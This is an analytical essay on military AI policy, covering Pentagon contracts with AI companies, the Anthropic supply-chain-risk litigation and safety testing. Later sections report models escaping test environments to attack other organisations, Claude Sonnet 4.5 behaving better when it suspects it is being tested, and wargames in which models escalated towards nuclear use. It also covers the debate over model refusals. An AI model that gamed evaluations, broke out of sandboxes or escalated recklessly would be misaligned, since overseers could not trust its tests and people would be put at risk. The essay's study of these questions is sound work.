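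Governments can reduce this danger, and the law requires them to take feasible precautions. South Korea built a separate data centre for defence, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon makes self-contained units for the Pentagon that can keep military data separate from civilian data. The Army plans to take computing power from commercial sites on its bases, which could mix military and civilian work if the same servers handle both. A data centre in Utah is much harder to reach than one in Dubai, but distance offers less protection against sabotage or a major power's missiles.

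Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army". That description does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target, but it may give an enemy an excuse to attack one. Attackers can also have other motives. Bego thinks Iran also wanted to damage the Gulf states' plans to build their economies around AI, which would have made the data centres tempting targets even without military customers. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such strikes can widen a conflict.

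### Whether smaller states can catch up

Other countries are responding to American and Chinese dominance with their own defence programmes. Bego reports that venture capital investment in dual-use AI in the European Union rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025. European technology companies used to be wary of military work, but some of the most valuable startups, such as Germany's Helsing, now mainly make military AI. Governments are also replacing American suppliers. For example, the Dutch defence ministry is building its own cloud for classified data. The chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, citing Europe's need for strategic autonomy.

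American policy has encouraged this. A CNAS (2025) commentary on the Action Plan described a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Bego expects the result to be a more fragmented field, in which governments pay extra for less advanced systems they trust, and national systems may stop working together.

Bego also argues that fragmentation could help smaller states catch up. Military orders helped create Silicon Valley, and armed forces elsewhere could be the first customers for local startups. Battlefield experience also helps. Ukraine's drone specialists have advised Gulf states and the American military on defending against Iranian drones. If the AI market crashed, latecomers could buy equipment cheaply and copy what had worked.

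The evidence that Europe can catch up is much stronger for military applications than for frontier AI. The European Union attracted only 6% of the world's venture capital investment in AI in 2025, against 75% for the United States, and an 80% rise from a low base does little to close that gap. Bego accepts that some of Europe's military dependencies may take more than a decade to replace. AI chips also lose value quickly, so equipment left over from a crash might not be worth much. Fragmentation makes catching up harder too, because if a dozen countries each pay for a national system, those systems may all be small.

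Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the arms race metaphor harms smaller states by making AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so no country can easily build everything itself. The essay recommends that governments find their weakest points, support open models and use public purchasing to help domestic firms. Vietnam, for example, combines a national technology company and research on local language models with foreign partnerships. This approach is more realistic for most countries than building a complete national system, but it would not protect them from a supplier that cut off its most advanced models or chips during a war.

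## What defence contracts do to AI companies' limits and incentives

AI companies write their own rules on military use and can change them when they want defence contracts. Google and OpenAI both dropped broad bans before signing their 2025 Pentagon contracts for frontier AI.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's part in Maven, which then analysed drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Maven continued without Google. The company removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead.

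OpenAI's rules prohibited military use and weapons development until January 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote them so that its work with the Pentagon could go ahead, while the company said it wanted to make them clearer. OpenAI did not depend on defence money at the time, so the prospect of contracts, or a change of mind about the rivalry with China, explains the decision better than dependence does.

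### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

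Besides the sale of software, all four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of data. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise", according to the contracts quoted by The Intercept. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, said company engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon. A supplier this close to its customer can warn it about a model's weaknesses, but also learns early what changes the customer wants.

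A company could sign a defence contract and keep its limits. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start, and it still won its contract.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

Limits can also be trained into a model. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. Version P00003 of OpenAI's contract, one of the released documents, describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are meant for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 that records their agreement to a version with that number.

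OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. It says that the document was an early Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

The Pentagon's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing marked this one as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told its reporters to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official then suggested it might be a draft, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman later said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

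The Pentagon evidently wanted a model that rarely refuses, since even OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed that wording. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. The agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of the text. Publishing that section would probably show whether OpenAI accepted the wording.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean only that the model should refuse less than public models do, which government specialists need. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. But "minimal" sets no lower limit on refusals,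 and a contract could instead list the requests a model should still decline.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Anthropic dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly accept. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both exclusions were in force.

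In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the military use a model for any purpose the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

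A contract clause that permits any lawful use lets the customer set some of the limits on its own use. The clause would be a modest demand if the law already covered everything that worried suppliers. But the law barely covers some of the disputed uses, such as analysing bulk data that agencies buy, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft wording. Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions, but only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael took this as questioning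 the operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the second threat treats the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a supply-chain risk.

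Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, but the talks continued. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", though they never reached a deal.

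### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, reported. One law is Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces. The other is Section 4713 of the code on public contracts, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. They define the risk differently:

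| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
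| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair hearing. Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo written after the announcements, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from this claim because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, which Michael had linked to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through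 the press".

The D.C. Circuit read the events differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its public statements. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority took "manipulate" to cover training a model to refuse certain tasks, even without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no such motive, but said Section 4713 does not require one.

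The courts' accounts of the government's motive are easier to reconcile than their rulings suggest. Anthropic probably lost the Pentagon's business because it refused the clause, as the government had tolerated its public advocacy for years before that. The public quarrel probably made the punishment harsher, because the Pentagon did not need to bar its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic if it only wanted a different supplier.

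National security claims influenced decisions at each stage in Washington. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon act before hearing from the supplier if it finds an "urgent national security interest", and Hegseth used that power. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, during the war with Iran. It weighed the Pentagon's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In securitisation theory's terms, the court accepted an exceptional measure, while Lin rejected one, writing that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

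On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only once, and the Section 4713 designation stands for now.

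### Who should decide what the model will refuse

The government's best argument is that a commander who depends on a tool has to know before an operation begins that it will do its job, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused government requests more than once, and that the dispute over an overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure what Claude would do. This concern applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that "unelected tech executives" should not hold a veto over the armed forces. Khlaaf, who opposes much military use of AI, also worries that companies are making decisions about warfare that belong to the state.

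Anthropic's best argument is that it announced its limits in advance and knows its product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed guardrails came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess the Pentagon's operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, so they can find out what it refuses to do. On this view, the exclusions are stated product limits, and a Pentagon that needs more can choose another supplier but has no reason to accuse Anthropic of sabotage.

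Anthropic's offer to let the Pentagon phone for permission in real time is the weakest part of its case, if Michael describes the offer correctly. Commanders know what to expect from a fixed exclusion, whereas an exception that depends on a phone call could leave soldiers waiting for a company's answer. But the offer was meant to relax Anthropic's exclusions, and the Pentagon could have declined it.

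Almost nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, and Lin explicitly said it may. The disagreement is over what else it may do to a supplier that refuses its demands. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts because it appears beside the words "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that the majority's reading lets the government blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even if they are lawful and applied in good faith. In response to a related argument that milder measures were available, the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

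Henderson's reading seems fairer to suppliers, and under it the Pentagon could still end a contract and require its contractors to use something else. His reading would be less convincing if Anthropic had hidden its restrictions or could change Claude in the field.

Seventeen former officials, including Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, wrote in a brief supporting a rehearing that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use one lawfully (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). If the Pentagon has no plans for such surveillance, that exclusion barely restricts it, and the dispute is mostly about who gets to decide.

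### Money and punishment

Direct defence revenue is a weak incentive for the largest AI companies. Government contracts made up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure may understate what the company had at stake, because the Pentagon had begun removing Claude months earlier. But even the full $200 million over two years would be small for a company valued at almost $2 trillion when it listed in November. A startup that sells mainly to the armed forces would have far more to lose.

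Indirect losses could be much larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic has kept growing despite these losses, and its reported valuation passed $900 billion after the exclusion. However, Lin's injunction suspended the broadest penalties within a month, so nobody knows what they would have cost.

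Legal punishment is a strong incentive, although it did not make Anthropic give in. Its main effect may be on other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The associations have an interest in saying so, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning gives their members grounds for that fear. National Law Review suggests that the government could now designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or an app developer because it can send out updates.

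The ruling may also encourage suppliers that want to avoid designation to put limits in contracts, where they are harder to enforce, instead of training them into models. In the California case, Anthropic's exclusions for the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the exclusions. The D.C. Circuit, however, objected to restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model.

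Some contractors may also go further than the law requires. The Justice Department told Lin's court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. But it is unclear whether the surviving ban covers tools that support a military contract only indirectly, such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

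The government has other powers that could hurt a supplier more. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the department relented. No public evidence connects the restrictions to the two exclusions, but a company deciding whether to defy the Pentagon would have reason to take them into account.

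### Competitors at the door

Replacement by competitors has the clearest effects of these pressures. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), although American forces had kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of the Pentagon for long, and the company lost whatever influence it had as a supplier.

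OpenAI's deal suggests that some limits can survive competition. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its contract bars domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. It added that wording on 2 March, three days after signing. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract because its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safety systems. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

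If those terms mean what they appear to mean, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, but critics doubt that they do. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the provision on intelligence agencies was in the contract. A former Pentagon official called the contract's reference to "intentional" surveillance a "get out of jail free card", presumably because an agency could say that it had collected Americans' data by accident. The Intercept itself reads the deal as allowing anything the government considers legal.

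On the evidence so far, competition pushes companies towards limits the Pentagon will accept. These may be real limits that matter little to the Pentagon, or loosely worded ones that it can interpret for itself. The Anthropic case also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safety systems, because the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could apply to them if they ever blocked a military task.

### Access to officials

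Access to officials seems to depend more on having a model the government wants than on accepting the government's terms. In April, weeks after the designation, Amodei had talks at the White House, which his company called productive, about Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Amodei had dinner with Trump in October. Yet on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael still called the company "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exclusions in the court record.

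Access may matter more for a company whose models are easy to replace. OpenAI said it made its deal partly to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies, which suggests that it valued good relations for their own sake. There is no evidence that this led it to accept any particular clause.

### Staff protest

Staff protest was once a strong pressure in the other direction. In 2018 it lost the Pentagon a supplier and led to Google's weapons pledge. It has achieved much less since. Google signed its classified agreement this April despite objections from some of its researchers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor, but their employers kept their contracts. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

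Protest could still work where a company depends on a small number of researchers who would leave if it dropped its limits. This may be partly why Anthropic held out, since it told the court that giving up the two exclusions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. But the Pentagon can now turn to at least seven other suppliers, which is a problem for protesters at one company as well as for the company itself.

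The other suppliers' contracts would show how much the limits have weakened. Biddle reports that The Intercept is still waiting for the classified-network agreements of Google, xAI and Anthropic. If Google's contains firm exclusions, Anthropic's loss will look more like the result of a bitter quarrel than of a general rule. If it contains only an "any lawful use" clause, a company probably has to be willing to lose military work to keep its own limits on it.

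## Does a security framing make AI more or less safe?

American officials have cited national security both as a reason to field AI sooner and as a reason to test it first. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told the Department of War to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### What "imperfect alignment" covers

On a mild reading, Hegseth made the obvious point that no model is perfectly aligned, so an army that waited for one would never use AI. But he applied the same comparison between the risks of delay and imperfect alignment to every use of AI, and estimated neither risk. A model that misreads travel claims does little harm, whereas one that ranks targets can get the wrong people killed. Whether a month's delay would be worse depends on whether the country is at war and what the troops would use in the meantime. Officials who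 assume in advance that delay is worse have little reason to compare the risks in each case.

Hegseth also left "alignment" undefined, as *Off Target* (2026) points out. This working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a model aligned if it pursues the objectives its users intend. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment more loosely, as whether a model's behaviour reflects human preferences or values. A commander might tolerate a model whose values differ slightly from his own, but not one that pursues the wrong objective.

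The memorandum calls for measures of speed, usage, effect on missions and "model objectivity", but its public text requires no measure of alignment. Hegseth may therefore not learn that a project's model is doing something nobody intended, though he will learn quickly if the project is late.

But his officials cannot waive tests that a statute requires. According to CNAS, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. These provisions create a minimum, but the agencies that want the models will write the standards.

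### Safety thresholds from the Cold War

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race is weakening safety rules that the military has relied on for decades. They start with the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act.

Their example of a standard with such thresholds is MIL-STD-882, which sets out how the Pentagon keeps its systems safe. Engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and the standard defines how much remaining risk is acceptable. For a missile launcher, they might list the ways it could injure its crew, design out as many as possible and compare the remaining risk with the threshold. Safety engineers often present the result as a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for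 a particular use and setting.

Some thresholds are numerical. On the scale of safety integrity levels, a system at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%.

The history of these methods is the strongest part of the argument. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, formalised risk analysis for nuclear technology while the United States was in a nuclear arms race. He thought technologists should measure risks and a democratic society should then decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power. If the United States could set such limits while competing with the Soviet Union, competition with China is a poor reason to abandon them.

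Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers have replaced these methods with general tests of what a model can do and with "red-teaming", or probing a model for harmful answers. They call this "safety revisionism". A good score on puzzles doesn't show that a model can safely help select targets, just as no regulator certifies an aircraft without knowing what kind it is. They criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. It tested general capabilities and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite Israel's use of language models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, despite evidence that such models were less accurate in Arabic. A mistranslation could feed into other software that recommends targets.

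These examples show that AI developers and some armed forces have departed from traditional safety engineering, but not that the Pentagon approved a particular system that MIL-STD-882 would have ruled out, or that fear of China was the reason. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A commander could fairly object that the comparison with people matters, because the alternative to a model is often an exhausted analyst.

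They are least convincing when they treat the danger of models acting on their own as speculative. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which models being tested gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Military safety engineers now have to plan for this kind of failure as well as familiar ones.

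### Whether fewer rules bring more security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a related argument about civilian rules in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety oversight in the hope of winning the AI race, and asks whether they get the security they were promised. He thinks the bargain makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

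- **The lead will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Rules slow companies down a great deal.** He argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty.
- **Going faster without safeguards makes the country safer.** He expects the opposite. In the near term, deregulation leaves cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation unchecked. Later it makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually it leads companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

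AISI's measurements of open-weight models are consistent with his answer to the first assumption. His answer to the second is weaker because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and lessons from car makers' experience with emission limits may not apply well to AI.

The obvious objection to Abiri's third answer is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company will release a comparable model within months, an American safety rule only delays the danger, though the delay is useful if hospitals and banks use it to repair their software. His argument is therefore more convincing for rules that give defenders time than for rules meant to prevent a capability from ever being released.

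### Theft protection, government testing and the Accord

The best argument that attention to security makes AI safer starts with preventing theft. Protecting a model's weights reduces the risk of misuse whether or not China is racing for dominance, but it does not make the model more reliable when its rightful owner uses it.

Concern about security has also led to more government testing. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails in order to beat China.

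Trump went further on 2 June with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under its voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

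Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while technology companies wanted 14. The White House had seemed ready to announce the order some weeks earlier, but abruptly pulled back after David Sacks reportedly phoned Trump to warn that it would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Security concerns therefore both prompted the review and nearly stopped it. In the terms Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use, risk language favoured testing, while threat language worked against it.

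The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. It must also have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check independently, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

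On 3 December, officials and the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

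The national security framing may deserve little credit for the Accord. Republic World reports that the Accord came after technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development to avoid risking a loss of control. They could have feared the technology itself even without a rival.

### Voluntary, partly secret and mostly civilian

None of the new arrangements is at once binding on companies, open to the public and aimed at military use:

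| Measure | Binding? | Public? | Aimed at military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release (June 2026) | No | The order is, but the framework and the test are not | No, it measures what a model could do in a cyberattack |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | "Morally", but not legally | The text is, but audit reports go to the company's board | No |
| Testing provisions in the 2026 defence act | Yes, on government agencies | The law is, but results may be classified | Yes |

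Trump's order expressly bars using the review as a basis for compulsory licensing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary too, although its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. A company can therefore choose who examines its models and, at least until the signatories agree on standards, how they are examined.

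The secrecy of the review has drawn the most criticism. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would give details only to participating companies. A letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime".

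There is a case for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but that reviewing AI models gives the government a head start on new means of cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private. The government could keep the test questions and any newly found software flaws secret while still publishing which models it reviewed, what counted as a failure and what happened afterwards.

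Secrecy is harder to defend when the testers are close to the people who want to use the models. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models to review, is part of the Pentagon. Officials had also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. These ties don't prove that anyone changed a result, but outsiders can't check results that are kept secret.

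The review also leaves out open-weight models. The Standard suggests this is probably meant to help American companies compete with China. Two of the Pentagon's suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection, make open models. Unless the Pentagon tests these models itself, soldiers could be using AI that no government agency has examined.

For now, treating AI as a security issue does more to protect the country from hackers and thieves than to protect soldiers and civilians from a military model's mistakes.

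### How a misaligned model could fail in military use

Conventional software still fails, even though engineers can read the rules it follows. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so engineers cannot predict what it will do by reading its code.

CNAS distinguishes a misaligned model from one that is merely unreliable. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could tell until conditions changed. A targeting model could likewise learn to look for something that happened to appear beside enemy vehicles in its training images, and making it more capable would only help it find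 the wrong targets faster.

War makes such failures more likely because it produces unfamiliar situations and enemies try to deceive the model. Military work also conflicts with companies' usual practice of training models to be honest and harmless, since soldiers legitimately keep secrets, mislead the enemy and use force. A military model has to do these things when authorised, and only then. The Pentagon wants models that rarely refuse, but that addresses only half of this problem, because a model that refuses less has not necessarily learned which orders are legitimate.

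Models can also behave better when they notice that they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A model could therefore pass a government review partly because it recognised the review. CNAS recommends building test environments that closely resemble real military systems. It also recommends having testers act as a misaligned model, with the same access to email and code, to see whether the military's controls would catch them.

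CNAS acknowledged in March that the worst behaviour had appeared in contrived experiments rather than in ordinary use. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July also began during testing, but their models broke into real organisations.

CNAS calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate and does not oppose Hegseth's aims, but it responds that as models become more capable, lack of trust will limit their usefulness more than lack of ability. If that is right, alignment helps make an army fast, because commanders won't give a model important work unless they can rely on it.

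### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented countries in wargames. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have produced some similar results.

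In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model.

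The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a deadline but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost by the deadline. There were few games, but the results are some evidence that a model tested in calm conditions may behave differently under the time pressure of a real crisis.

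Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the defence contractor Scale AI, ran a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these recommended only threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

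The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. An officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

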